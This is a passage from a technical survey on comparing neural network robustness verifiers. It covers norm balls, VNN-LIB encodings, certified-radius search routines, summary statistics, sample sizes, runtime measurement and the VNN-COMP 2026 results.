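- The convex hull subtracts the two largest contributions and arrives at −10.6, which is exact.

Carried through the small network of the example, only the third bound is tight enough to prove the property.

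For images with many pixels, the stretched l_1 ball has almost the same volume as the convex hull and far less than the box. Its bounds are still much worse than those of the hull, and in the experiments with t above 4 they were also worse than those of the box. This is because a linear function reaches its minimum over the ball at a corner, and the corners extend far beyond the permitted pixel values, even though they add very little volume.

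The same issue affects ordinary l_1 comparisons. Suppose two pixels have weights 4 and 3, each can fall by at most 1 before it reaches zero, and the l_1 radius is 2. The dual norm alone subtracts 2·4 = 8. A tool that accounts for the pixel limits subtracts 4 + 3 = 7 and may certify more. The limits are easy to apply under l_inf because the overlap of two boxes is a box. Under l_2 and l_1 the overlap is a new shape, and not every method supports it. According to Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, the 2021 method of Behl and colleagues cannot intersect its l_1 shape with a box. In a fair comparison, the pixel limits must apply to every tool and every attack, or to none of them.

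Exact input bounds are not enough for a proof if the hidden-layer bounds are loose. With t = 1, the new bounds alone verified 94 of the 97 robust images on a fully connected MNIST network, between 36 and 57 of about 95 on three convolutional ones, and none on the largest MNIST network or on any Fashion-MNIST or CIFAR-10 network. The method changes only the input step, so it still derives its lines from one neuron's range at a time.

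It is more useful inside CoVerD, a complete l_0 verifier that covers all choices of t pixels with larger groups of pixels and checks each group separately. Better bounds let CoVerD use fewer, larger groups. On its hardest benchmarks, running time fell by a factor of 1.24 to 7.07, with a geometric mean of 3.16. Those runs used eight A100 GPUs and took up to five hours per image.

### Why competition specifications are boxes

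VNN-COMP instances use VNN-LIB, a text format that lists constraints on a network's inputs and outputs. A robustness instance usually sets a lower and an upper limit on every input coordinate, which produces the boxes mentioned earlier. Boxes also suit networks other than image classifiers, such as an aircraft controller whose inputs are distances, angles and speeds. Each of these inputs has its own range, and no single norm would suit them all.

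Version 2.0 of the format appeared in 2026. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, give it a formal grammar with addition, subtraction, multiplication and comparisons. That is enough for an l_2 ball. Around the point (0.2, 0.7) with radius 0.3, the constraint is

(X0 − 0.2)·(X0 − 0.2) + (X1 − 0.7)·(X1 − 0.7) ≤ 0.09

An l_1 ball is harder to express because the grammar has no absolute value. Writing a separate linear constraint for every combination of signs takes four constraints for two pixels and 2^784 for an MNIST image. A shorter encoding declares a trivial second network, which the new version permits, and uses its inputs as extra variables t_i. Each t_i must be at least X_i − c_i and at least c_i − X_i, where c is the original image, and the sum of the t_i must be at most the radius. This takes 1,569 constraints for 784 pixels.

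Ladner and colleagues list nonlinear operations among the additions in version 2.0, but Roy and colleagues state that the arithmetic is the same as in version 1.0. The difference may be small in practice, because version 1.0 had no formal syntax and each tool accepted its own variant.

Declaring a variable as a 32-bit float also makes the arithmetic in the constraint 32-bit, so rounding errors in a sum of 784 squares slightly change the ball being tested. The type "real" avoids this, but it also lets the verifier treat the network's arithmetic as exact, which can hide rounding errors in the network itself.

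A file that expresses an l_2 ball is useful only if the tools can read it. *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* describes named subsets of the language and a standard command with which a verifier reports what it supports. In the 2026 competition, all 24 benchmarks of the regular track still came in both versions, and tools fell back on version 1.0 when they couldn't recognize something. This is risky for an l_2 ball because the older file may contain the enclosing box instead. The tool then has to solve a much harder problem, and any counterexample it finds may lie in a corner outside the ball. For now, it is safer to set the norm and radius through each tool's own interface, and then check that the tool applies them correctly by running it on a linear classifier, where the correct radius is known.

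### Common radii, and why equal ones mislead

These are the radii used in the tests of image classifiers described so far:

| Dataset | l_inf | l_2 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.15 to 0.3; 1.0 for one small network |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 and 8/255 | 8/255 to 32/255; 0.5 for training against several norms |
| CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | 1/255 | none |

No l_1 radius is comparably common. The MaxLin experiments, for example, reported average certified l_1 radii instead.

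A radius of 8/255 allows much larger changes under l_inf than under l_2. One step of brightness in an ordinary image file is 1/255. An l_inf radius of 8/255 lets all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image change by eight steps each, while an l_2 radius of 8/255 lets 64 of them change by one step each. SDP-CROWN's 63.5 percent on ConvLarge is for the l_2 radius, so it covers only very small changes, and it would be a mistake to compare it with an l_inf result at 8/255.

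Using the same radius for every norm would not test the tools fairly either. At any radius, the l_1 ball lies inside the l_2 ball, which lies inside the l_inf ball. The share of truly robust images therefore cannot fall from l_inf to l_2 to l_1, whatever the network. In a table with a radius of 0.3 in every column, the differences between columns would mostly reflect this ordering.

Scaling the radii by a fixed factor does not make the norms comparable, because no factor makes their balls coincide. Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024), in *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, used 8/255 for l_inf and 0.5 for l_2 on CIFAR-10. Neither ball contains the other, because the l_2 ball lets a single value change by 0.5 and the l_inf ball lets all values change by 8/255 at once. A network with certified training for l_inf had a certified accuracy of 6 percent under l_2, and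 one trained for l_2 had zero under l_inf. These figures reflect the weakness of both the networks and the verifier, but they strongly suggest that certified accuracy in one norm is a poor predictor of certified accuracy in another.

Jiang and colleagues also propose a score for users who care about several norms, the share of images certified in all of the balls at once. This score depends on the chosen radii as much as any other. If one ball is much harder to certify than the rest, the combined score is close to the score for that ball alone.

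### Testing a range up to the attack distance

The right radii to test depend on the network and the norm. They can be scaled to the attack distance, since no sound verifier can certify a larger radius. In the 2026 affine-image experiments, the methods gave similar bounds at small radii, but the bounds from α-CROWN and SDP-CROWN worsened much faster than the new method's as the radius grew, so testing only one small radius would have missed the difference.

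For each network and each norm, the radii can be set as follows:

1. Run an attack designed for that norm on the tuning images, and record the attack distance for every correctly classified one.
2. Take the median of these distances as the unit for that network and norm.
3. Test all tools at, say, 10, 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of the median.
4. Plot verified accuracy against radius for each tool, together with the share of images that the attack fails to break at that radius.

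If the median l_2 attack distance is 0.8, the radii are 0.08, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Adding a commonly used radius helps others compare their results.

The plot also connects the two questions a tool may answer. If accuracy counts only correctly classified images, the area under a tool's curve is its average certified radius. Take tools A and B from the first section, with radii of 0.9 and 0.9 for A and 1.1 and 0.3 for B. A's curve stays at 100 percent up to 0.9, so the area is 0.9. B's curve is at 100 percent up to 0.3 and at 50 percent from there to 1.1, so the area is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. (This assumes that a tool which certifies a radius also certifies every smaller one, which a time limit or an unlucky search can occasionally violate.)

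Both SDP-CROWN papers plot the average lower bound on the margin and mark the radius at which it reaches zero. The 2026 paper calls this the average certified radius, but it is not the mean of the images' certified radii. If the bound is 1 − ε on one image and 9 − 3ε on another, the certified radii are 1 and 3, and their mean is 2. The average bound is 5 − 2ε, which reaches zero at 2.5. Images with large margins increase the radius at which the average bound reaches zero, so it should not appear in a table beside true averages.

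The attack needs as much care as the verifiers because it sets both the unit and the ceiling. On the fully connected MNIST network, the ceiling fell from 54 percent in 2025 to 50.5 percent in 2026 at the same l_2 radius. If the attack is weaker in one norm than in another, the radii in the first norm will be too large, and every verifier will look worse there than it is.

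## Computing the certified radius the same way for every tool

A tool that only checks one given radius needs a search to find the largest radius it can certify. Each check in that search is called a probe. Different search routines can return different radii for the same verifier, so a comparison needs to use the same routine and settings for every tool.

### The search, step by step

The search keeps two numbers. *Low* is the largest radius the tool has proved so far and starts at 0. *High* is the smallest radius it has failed to prove, and it has no value until the first failure.

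1. Probe a starting radius, such as 0.1.
2. Double the radius after each proof, or halve it after each failure, until there has been one proof and one failure.
3. Probe the midpoint between low and high. A proof raises low to the midpoint, and a failure lowers high to it.
4. Repeat step 3 until the gap between low and high is at most 1 percent of low.
5. Return low.

The search also needs an upper limit, at which it stops and reports the radius as at least that value, and a lower limit, below which it reports zero.

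The two-neuron network from the previous section can serve as a test. Under l_2, bound propagation proved that the network's margin is at least 1 − 1.707ε, so the largest radius it can certify is 0.5858.

| Probe | Radius | Proved bound on the margin | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.829 | 0.1 | none |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.659 | 0.2 | none |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.317 | 0.4 | none |
| 4 | 0.8 | −0.366 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
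| 5 | 0.6 | −0.024 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.146 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 7 | 0.55 | 0.061 | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| 8 | 0.575 | 0.018 | 0.575 | 0.6 |
| 9 | 0.5875 | −0.003 | 0.575 | 0.5875 |
| 10 | 0.5813 | 0.008 | 0.5813 | 0.5875 |
| 11 | 0.5844 | 0.002 | 0.5844 | 0.5875 |

The search returns 0.5844, which is 0.2 percent below 0.5858, the largest radius the tool could have certified. The next midpoint would have been 0.5859, which is closer to 0.5858, but returning it would be a mistake because the tool cannot certify it.

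### What the MaxLin and CNN-Cert routines return

Xiao and colleagues' pseudocode for MaxLin mistakenly returns a radius it hasn't tested. The search starts at 0.005, assumes an upper limit of 1 and runs exactly 15 probes. After each probe, it replaces the current radius with the next candidate, so it never tests the last candidate, which is the one it returns.

On the same two-neuron network under l_2, this routine doubles the radius from 0.005 to 0.32, fails at 0.64, and then bisects between the two. The tool certifies 0.585 but not 0.5875, the last two radii tried, and the routine returns their midpoint, 0.58625, which is slightly more than the tool can certify. The network is still robust at that radius because the minimal adversarial distance is 0.707. Under l_inf, however, the certifiable radius and the minimal adversarial distance are both 0.5, so the network is not robust at the 0.50125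 that the routine returns.

The paper also gives 2⁻¹⁵, or about 0.00003, as the maximum gap between the limits after 15 probes. That would be true if the routine halved the interval from 0 to 1 at every probe. Here the doubling takes eight probes, and the final gap is 0.0025, about 80 times as large. The gap is smaller for smaller radii. For a radius near 0.02, typical of MaxLin's l_inf results on MNIST, it is about 0.00001. The reported radius exceeds the proved one by at most half the gap, which is far too little to change the published ranking, but a certified radius has to be proved in full, however small the error.

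A program can differ from its pseudocode. The README of *CNN-Cert* specifies 15 steps of binary search but doesn't state which value the program returns. A simple safeguard is to run the verifier once more at exactly the returned radius. If the proof succeeds, that radius is certified. Otherwise, the last radius logged as proved should replace it.

*Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives a simpler routine that does this correctly. It repeatedly halves the interval from 0 to 0.256 until it is shorter than 0.001, then returns the lower end.

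### One rival class or all of them

Targeted and untargeted radii, defined in the first section, can differ widely. Suppose a tool certifies radii of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.08 for one image against three rival classes. The untargeted radius is the smallest, 0.02. If the target is drawn at random, the expected radius is 0.05, two and a half times as large. Some programs also offer the runner-up class or the least likely class as the target, which gives different radii again.

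If the comparison uses random targets, every tool needs the same target for each image. Untargeted radii avoid the problem and are closer to what most users want to know.

Published tables don't always make the choice clear. MaxLin's pseudocode requires a proof against every rival class, but its tests under three norms ran in the CNN-Cert framework, whose sample logs list a random target. If those tests also used random targets, that could explain part of the gap noted earlier between MaxLin's average radii in CNN-Cert and in ERAN.

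The certified radius also depends on how a tool compares class scores. MaxLin's pseudocode bounds each score separately and checks that the lowest possible score of the predicted class is at least the highest possible score of each rival. Bounding the margin (the difference between the two scores) directly can certify a larger radius. For example, suppose the two scores are x + 1 and x, with x = 0 at the original input. The margin is always 1, so no change to x alters the prediction. Separate bounds over a ball of radius ε allow the first score to fall to 1 − ε and the second to rise to ε, so the check fails once ε exceeds 0.5. Adding a final linear layer that computes the margins lets every tool use the tighter check.

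Randomized smoothing has a similar choice. The formula given earlier, σ · Φ⁻¹(p), treats all rival classes as one. A second formula uses the probability q of the strongest single rival:

σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that the merged formula never gives a larger radius than the second and certifies nothing when p is at most 1/2. For example, with p = 0.45 and q = 0.2, the second formula gives a radius of 0.36σ, while the merged one gives none. A table of smoothing results should use one formula throughout.

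### Limits, tolerance and time

An upper limit on the radius that suits l_inf can cut off larger radii in l_2 and l_1. Xiao and colleagues justify their limit of 1 by noting that pixel values lie between 0 and 1. That works for l_inf, where a ball of radius 1 around any image contains every valid image, but two MNIST images can be up to 28 apart in l_2 and 784 in l_1.

l_1 radii can exceed 1. On a two-layer MNIST network in the *CNN-Cert* paper, attacks needed an average l_1 distance of 15.3. CNN-Cert certified 0.327 on average, and a simple global Lipschitz bound certified 0.987. An average so close to 1 probably includes images above 1, and a search with a limit of 1 would have cut their radii off. The cutoff would have been easy to miss, because MaxLin's routine never tests the limit itself and returns 0.9986 even for a tool that can certify a radius of 5.

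The cap probably had little effect on the MaxLin experiments, where the largest average l_1 radius was 0.383. A safer limit is the attack distance for each image in the norm being tested. If a tool reports a larger certified radius, either the proof or the attack is wrong.

Every probe needs to use the same limits on pixel values and the same pixel scale. These settings can easily differ when one tool uses its own built-in search and another runs inside the experimenter's search.

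The tolerance should be much smaller than the differences the comparison reports. A tenth of the smallest difference of interest is a reasonable choice. Liu and colleagues' tolerance of 0.001 is about 4 percent of the average radius on their first network, 0.0227. That was fine for their purpose of separating correctly classified images from adversarial ones, but it could hide a 2 percent difference between two verifiers. Equal tolerances also matter because the search always rounds down, so a coarser search underestimates the radius more. According to the CNN-Cert README, Fast-Lin may use fewer than 15 steps, which puts it at a slight disadvantage.

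A time limit can apply to each probe or to the whole search. With 60 seconds per probe, the 11 probes in the table could take up to 11 minutes. With 60 seconds for the whole search, each probe gets less than six seconds on average, and a poor starting value wastes some of that time. A limit on the whole search is closer to what a user experiences, while a limit per probe is better for studying how tight a method's bounds are. Either is fair if it applies to every tool, but radii computed under one should not be compared with radii computed under the other.

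### Time-outs

When a complete tool runs out of time, the search has to count the probe as a failure even if the input is robust, so the certified radius depends on the time budget. Suppose the true distance is 0.70 and a tool needs one second to prove 0.50, a minute for 0.60 and an hour for 0.69. It will certify a little over 0.50 with ten seconds per probe and almost 0.70 with two hours.

It therefore helps to record separately the smallest radius at which the tool found an adversarial example and the smallest at which it stopped without an answer. Bosman, Berger and colleagues do this over a fixed grid of radii in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*. If a tool proves robustness at radius 0.003, times out at the next few radii and then finds an adversarial example, they record 0.003 as the certified radius. They call the difference between 0.003 and the radius where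 the adversarial example was found the "verification gap". If the tool resolves every radius, the gap equals one grid step.

They allowed an hour for each probe. This table shows some of their l_inf results on test images. GTSRB is a dataset of traffic signs.

| Network | Training | Images with unresolved probes in the gap | Average gap | Grid step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small fully connected | ordinary | 5% | 0.002 | 0.002 |
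| MNIST, small fully connected | adversarial | 35% | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| MNIST, convSmall | ordinary | 76% | 0.012 | 0.002 |
| MNIST, convMedG | adversarial, radius 0.1 | 99% | 0.053 | 0.002 |
| GTSRB, large fully connected | adversarial | 85% | 0.029 | 0.004 |

The first row is close to an exact measurement. In the fourth row, the average gap is more than 25 grid steps, even though α,β-CROWN had an hour per probe. On a fully connected CIFAR-10 network with adversarial training, no probe succeeded for 62 percent of the images. Bisection places most of its probes at radii near the true distance, where both a proof and a counterexample are hard to find, and Bosman and colleagues trace the time-outs to these radii.

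### Proofs that fail at a smaller radius

If an input is robust at one radius, it is robust at every smaller one. Bisection relies on this, but a verifier may prove robustness at one radius and fail at a smaller one, because many tools choose their enclosing lines using heuristics that depend on the radius.

An invented example shows what can happen. Take one input x, with the original value 0, and the margin

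g(x) = ReLU(2·ReLU(x) − 1) + 1.5 − 2x

This margin never falls below 0.5, so the input is robust at every radius. Suppose a tool finds neuron ranges with intervals. Suppose it also follows the common rule of giving the lower line of an unstable ReLU slope 1 if the range reaches at least as far above zero as below it, and slope 0 otherwise. For a ball of radius ε, the inner ReLU's input lies between −ε and ε, so its lower line has slope 1. The outer ReLU's input lies between −1 and 2ε − 1.

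- If ε is below 1, the outer ReLU's lower line is zero. The proved bound is 1.5 − 2ε, which is positive only for ε below 0.75.
- If ε is 1 or more, the outer lower line has slope 1. The margin is then at least (2x − 1) + 1.5 − 2x = 0.5, which is positive at any radius.

The tool proves robustness at radius 0.7, fails at 0.8 and succeeds again at 1. A doubling search that starts at 0.1 tests 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, then settles just below 0.75. One that starts at 0.5 tests 1 and 2 and continues to the upper limit.

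Both answers are sound, since a proof at radius 1 also covers every smaller radius, but the first search missed the larger radius. Tools that optimise their slopes for a limited number of steps, or that split neurons until time runs out, can behave irregularly for similar reasons. Probing every tool on the same grid of radii and keeping the largest radius it proves removes the effect of the starting value, though it takes more probes than bisection.

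### Why complete tools end up with the same radius

Given enough time, a complete tool proves robustness at every radius below the minimal adversarial distance and finds an adversarial example at every radius above it. The minimal distance therefore stays between low and high, and when the search stops, low is within the tolerance of that distance.

Two complete tools with the same search settings then return practically the same radius for every image, so they can be compared only on running time. If their average radii differ, at least one of them timed out or contains an error.

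An incomplete tool has no such guarantee, but on a small network its radii can be compared with the exact ones. Liu and colleagues ran the verifier ERAN in its complete and incomplete modes on an MNIST network with about 100 neurons. On images where the incomplete mode certified a nonzero radius, that radius was between 44 and 100 percent of the exact one. A complete probe took 11 seconds on average and an incomplete one less than a second. On a convolutional network, the complete mode could not finish within several days.

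Some tools based on mixed-integer programming directly minimise the distance to an adversarial example, so they need no search over radii. Their results belong in the same table if the tools report the proved lower bound on that distance. When the solver stops early, the best adversarial example found so far gives only an upper bound.

### Summarising the radii

The first section showed that mean radius and verified accuracy can rank two tools differently. A few images with large radii can also pull the mean away from other summaries, as in these invented radii for another pair of tools.

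| Image | Tool A | Tool B | A divided by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.110 | 0.040 | 2.75 |
| Mean | 0.030 | 0.024 | |
| Median | 0.010 | 0.020 | |
| Verified accuracy at 0.015 | 20% | 100% | |
| Verified accuracy at 0.050 | 20% | 0% | |

A's mean certified radius is 25 percent larger than B's, but B's median is twice A's. Verified accuracy is higher for B at a radius of 0.015 and higher for A at 0.050.

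The last column gives the ratio of A's certified radius to B's on each image. The geometric mean of the five ratios, which is the fifth root of their product, is 0.70, so A's radius is typically 30 percent smaller than B's. A geometric mean suits ratios because a ratio of 2 on one image and 1/2 on another cancel out. Xiao and colleagues instead divide one tool's average radius by the other's, which would give 1.25 here and can hide that a tool did worse on most images.

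When comparing two verifiers on one network, the ratio of their certified radii on each image is usually the most informative single number, because the true distance is the same for both. The ratio is zero or undefined when a tool certifies nothing for an image. Counting those images separately is better than dropping them, because dropping them would reward the tool for failing on hard images. The median is useful when the search has cut off some radii at its upper limit, because the cutoff doesn't change it as long as fewer than half the images are affected.

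### Robustness distributions

The full set of radii contains more information than any of these summaries. Bosman and colleagues call it a robustness distribution and plot, for each radius, the share of correctly classified images whose certified radius is at most that value. Subtracting this share from one gives the curve of verified accuracy from the previous section.

Their results for 12 MNIST networks with ordinary training show why one radius is not enough. At an l_inf radius of 0.012, which many studies use, the network they call "net" had a verified accuracy of 100 percent on training images and "relu_4_1024" had 93 percent. At 0.04 the order was reversed, with 49 percent for net and 66 percent for relu_4_1024. Plotting verified accuracy against radius can also compare verifiers on a single network. If one tool's curve is higher at every radius, that tool is better on that network.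 If the curves cross, the plot shows which tool is better at each radius.

For each tool that times out, it is useful to plot two curves, one for the certified radii and one for the smallest radii with known adversarial examples. The true curve lies between them. If the gap is wide, the results reflect the time limit as much as the network's robustness.

Which summary statistic to use depends partly on how the radii are distributed. Liu and colleagues reported that the radii of correctly classified images often follow a normal distribution. Bosman and colleagues tested 12 networks and found that the radii for 11 of them were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the radii are normally distributed. In a log-normal distribution, the median equals the geometric mean, and a long tail of large radii pulls the ordinary mean above both.

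The evidence for the log-normal shape is limited. The tests used at most 100 images per network, and failing to reject a distribution with so few images doesn't show that it is correct. Most of the adversarially trained networks that could be measured reliably did not fit it. The shape is therefore not a sound basis for filling in missing radii, but taking logarithms before averaging is sensible in any case.

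Bosman and colleagues also found that images that are hard for one network are often not hard for another. Across pairs of networks, the rank correlation between the radii of the same test images averaged only 0.39.

### The case against the average certified radius

The strongest published criticism of the mean is *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024), which argues that researchers in that field should stop using it. The paper's version of the metric gives misclassified images a radius of zero.

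They start with a classifier that always predicts the same class. It is useless, but nothing can change its prediction, so its radius on images of that class grows without limit as the number of noisy samples increases. On a dataset with two equally common classes, they compare it with a classifier that is right on 90 percent of the noisy copies of every image. With noise level 1 and 99.9 percent confidence, the average radii are:

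| Samples per image | Always the same class | Right on 90% of noisy copies |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The order changes twice, and beyond 200 samples the useless classifier stays ahead.

This happens because the formula σ · Φ⁻¹(p) rises very steeply as p approaches 1. At noise level 1, raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy image adds about 0.7 to its radius, the same amount as raising p from 0 to 0.76 on a hard image. Training methods that aim to raise the average radius therefore gain most from easy images.

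To test this, Sun and colleagues built a training method that deliberately neglects hard images. It drops them partway through training, shows the network easy images more often and searches for noise that still causes errors on the easy ones. This method achieved the highest average radius on CIFAR-10. The table compares it with plain training on noisy images, at noise level 1. The last five columns give certified accuracy in percent at different l_2 radii.

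| Training | Average radius | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain noise | 0.534 | 51.5 | 44.1 | 36.5 | 23.8 | 6.0 |
| Neglects hard images | 0.844 | 42.0 | 39.4 | 36.5 | 31.1 | 20.6 |

The average radius rose by 58 percent, while accuracy at radius 0 fell by more than nine points. Sun and colleagues acknowledge the gains at large radii, but someone who needs protection only up to 0.25 would be better off with the plain method. Of the 13 papers they surveyed, ten adapted the network and claimed the best results. Seven of those ten based the claim on average radius alone, without higher accuracy at every radius.

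Only part of this applies to deterministic verifiers. A comparison of verifiers keeps the network fixed, so no tool can raise its score by giving up on a class, and there is no sampling formula that becomes steep near 1. But large radii on easy images can still dominate the mean, and a complete tool's time limit has an effect similar to the number of samples. It still seems reasonable to report the mean for verifiers, provided that the verified accuracy curve is reported with it.

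For smoothing, Sun and colleagues recommend reporting certified accuracy at several radii, choosing the best noise level for each. If the number of samples varies between studies, they suggest publishing the distribution of p instead. One model is then clearly better than another if, for every threshold from 0.5 to 1, it has a larger share of images with p above that threshold.

### How many images a difference needs

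Small samples are common because slow tools limit how many images a comparison can include. Xiao and colleagues defend their use of 10 images by citing an earlier finding from *CNN-Cert*, which compared 10 images with 100, not 1,000, and only on some networks.

A paired interval is a better way to judge whether a sample is large enough. For each image, take the logarithm of one tool's radius divided by the other's. For small differences this is close to the percentage difference. With n images, an average difference m and a standard deviation s, a 95 percent interval for the difference is approximately

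m ± 2 · s/√n

The factor should be 2.26 instead of 2 for 10 images, because 10 images give only a rough estimate of s. Suppose one tool's radii are 3 percent larger on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percent. With 10 images the interval runs from about −0.6 to 6.6 percent, so the other tool could still be better. With 100 images it runs from 2 to 4 percent.

To plan a comparison, the experimenter can estimate s on the tuning images and then choose n. The number of images that gives an 80 percent chance of an interval excluding zero is about 7.84 · (s/D)², where D is the true difference:

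| True difference | s = 5% | s = 10% | s = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 196 | 784 | 3,136 |
| 2% | 49 | 196 | 784 |
| 5% | 8 | 32 | 126 |
| 10% | 2 | 8 | 32 |

The smallest entries are too optimistic because the formula treats s as known. At least 30 images is a sensible minimum.

Testing both tools on the same images keeps the number of images needed manageable. Suppose the radii vary between images with a standard deviation of 40 percent of the mean. Detecting a 2 percent difference would take about 6,300 images per tool if each tool had its own random images. With shared images, it would take 49 if the difference between the tools had a standard deviation of 5 percent.

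Verified accuracy at a fixed radius needs a different calculation, because only the images on which the tools disagree help to tell them apart. If two tools were equally good, each would be equally likely to verify any such image. One tool would then verify all of them by chance about 3 percent of the time if there were six, and about 6 percent of the time if there were five. By the usual 5 percent standard, a tool therefore has to verify at least six more images than the other, even if the other verifies none that it misses. That is a lead of 3 percentage points on 200 images, the number used in the previous section's l_2 experiments, and 6 points on 100 images.

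If the disagreements go both ways, the lead has to be larger. When six images favour one tool and one favours the other, the chance of a split at least that uneven is 12.5 percent, so a lead of five images would not be convincing. A table with only the two totals omits the number of disagreements, which is a good reason to publish the result for every image.

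## Measuring runtime on shared hardware

A published runtime depends on which steps the experimenter timed, which machine they used and how they counted instances that never finished. Each can affect a verifier's rank as much as the verifier itself does.

### What one runtime covers

Authors report runtimes in three main units. Time per decision is how long a tool takes to prove, or fail to prove, that one image is robust at one radius. Time per certified radius covers every radius tried in the search, and every rival class if the tool handles them one at a time. Time per dataset adds one-off work such as loading the network.

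Converting runtime from seconds per decision to seconds per radius can reverse a ranking. Suppose tool A takes 2 seconds per decision and checks one rival class at a time, while tool B takes 5 seconds per decision but checks all nine rivals of a CIFAR-10 image together. If the search takes 11 probes, as in the previous section's example, A takes 2 · 11 · 9 = 198 seconds per radius and B takes 5 · 11 = 55.

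Some tables put different units in one column. Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*, present a classifier whose score is a convex function of the image's features. A convex function never falls below its tangent plane, so one forward and one backward pass through the network give a certified radius in any norm, though only for inputs of one chosen class, such as malware. These are some of their average runtimes for telling the digits 3 and 8 apart:

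| Method | Seconds | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|
| Feature-convex network | 0.0016 | a radius, from a formula |
| l_inf-distance network | 0.138 | a radius, by binary search |
| Randomized smoothing, Gaussian noise | 2.16 | a radius, from many noisy copies |
| α,β-CROWN | 6.09 | one decision at one radius |

The paper explains the differences in footnotes, but a reader who divides one entry by another will still get the wrong ratio. At 6.09 seconds per decision, 11 probes with α,β-CROWN would take 67 seconds, but they could take far less if the tool started only once. α,β-CROWN took almost as long, 6.14 seconds, on malware images with over 300 times as many pixels, so most of the six seconds was probably startup. VNN-COMP measured a startup time of 5.6 seconds for the 2026 version. If startup took that long here, a search that starts the tool once would take about 11 seconds. The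 methods also ran on different networks, and α,β-CROWN had a smaller one to keep its runtime manageable.

Lipschitz methods raise a similar problem. In the l_2 experiments of Chiu and colleagues, SDP-CROWN took 73 seconds per image on the largest network, or about four hours for 200 images. They compared it with a Lipschitz product that depends only on the weights, so one computation serves every image. When a Lipschitz constant takes longer to compute, the time per image depends heavily on the number of images. A constant that takes 600 seconds adds 3 seconds per image for 200 images and 0.06 seconds for 10,000. Reporting the one-off time and the time per image separately lets readers work out the total for their own dataset.

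### Identical machines or machines of equal cost

Running every tool on the same machine keeps hardware differences out of the comparison. This works well if all the tools use only the CPU, or if all of them also use a GPU. In a mixed comparison, the CPU-only tools leave the GPU idle, even though it is the most expensive part of the machine.

Giving each tool a machine of the same price solves that problem and shows users how much they can verify for a given sum. But the result then depends on a cloud provider's prices, which change, and on how well each team chose its machine.

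The number of instances a machine can process at once matters too. König points out that a CPU tool can work on a different instance on each core, while a GPU tool usually needs the whole GPU for one. Suppose a CPU tool takes 60 seconds per image on one core and a GPU tool takes 2 seconds. For a single image, the GPU tool is 30 times as fast. For 64 images, a 64-core machine could finish in about a minute, while the GPU tool would take 128 seconds. (In practice the 64 jobs would slow one another down by competing for memory.)

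König compared CPU and GPU tools both separately and at equal cost. The CPU tools had 3,600 seconds per instance on one core. A comparable cloud machine cost $0.0464 an hour and one with a GPU cost $2.176, so for the equal-cost comparison he cut the GPU tools' time by a factor of 46.9, to about 77 seconds. GPU tools were still the most cost-efficient in many cases. But on networks with tanh activations, the CPU tool VeriNet solved many instances that α,β-CROWN could not within the reduced time.

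He calls this analysis illustrative, and the factor depends heavily on the choice of machines. The GPU machine had many processor cores, and one with fewer cores and the same graphics card would have been cheaper.

A comparison can include both designs with little extra effort. The same-machine results help explain why one algorithm is faster, and the equal-cost results are more useful for choosing which tool to run.

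### How VNN-COMP 2026 ranked the tools

VNN-COMP uses the equal-cost design. In 2026 each team chose one of three Amazon cloud machines:

| Machine | Virtual processor cores | Memory | Graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| p3.2xlarge | 8 | 61 GB | V100, 16 GB |
| m5.16xlarge | 64 | 256 GB | none |
| g5.8xlarge | 32 | 128 GB | A10G, 24 GB |

Ten teams chose the g5, three chose the m5 and none chose the p3. PyRAT ran on the m5 in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* and on the g5 a year later, so its results from the two years reflect changes in both hardware and software. NNV uses the GPU only for its probabilistic mode, so its team's choice of the g5 left its exact methods with half the processor cores they would have had on the m5.

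A tool earned 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample within the time limit and nothing for a time-out. It lost points for wrong answers, which the next section covers. For each of the 24 benchmarks in the regular track, the organisers divided each tool's points by the highest total any tool reached on that benchmark and multiplied by 100. They then added up these scores, so the highest possible total was 2,400.

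This is the outcome, as Ladner and colleagues report it:

| Tool | Score | Machine | Reported as proved | Counterexamples | Startup overhead (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | g5 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 5.6 |
| vibecheck | 2278.6 | g5 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 1.7 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | g5 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 7.5 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | g5 | 1,639 | 998 | 3.2 |
| NNV | 1149.5 | g5 | 1,028 | 963 | 8.2 |
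| CORA | 1055.5 | g5 | 878 | 898 | 1.0 |
| Bright | 1000.5 | g5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 2.9 |
| n2v | 984.5 | g5 | 632 | 1,045 | 4.1 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | m5 | 544 | 1,007 | 3.6 |
| ACT | 650.3 | g5 | 799 | 759 | 10.9 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | m5 | 683 | 695 | 0.9 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | m5 | 204 | 355 | 7.4 |
| Agate | 0 | g5 | 254 | 0 | 2.7 |

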